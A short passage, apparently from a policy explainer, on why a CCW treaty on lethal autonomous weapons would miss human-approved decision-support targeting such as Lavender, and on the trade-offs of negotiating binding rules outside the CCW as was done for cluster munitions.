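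A treaty on autonomous weapons would also leave out most of the systems associated with civilian deaths so far. According to available accounts, people approved the strikes on Lavender's targets and the strike on the school in Minab. Rules for decision-support software would have to cover how old the records are, how long people have to review them and whether the evidence is independent, but the CCW mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons.

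States that want binding rules sooner could negotiate outside the CCW, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did in 2008. No single government could then veto the text. But the United States and Russia never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and if they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind two of the armed forces developing such weapons fastest.
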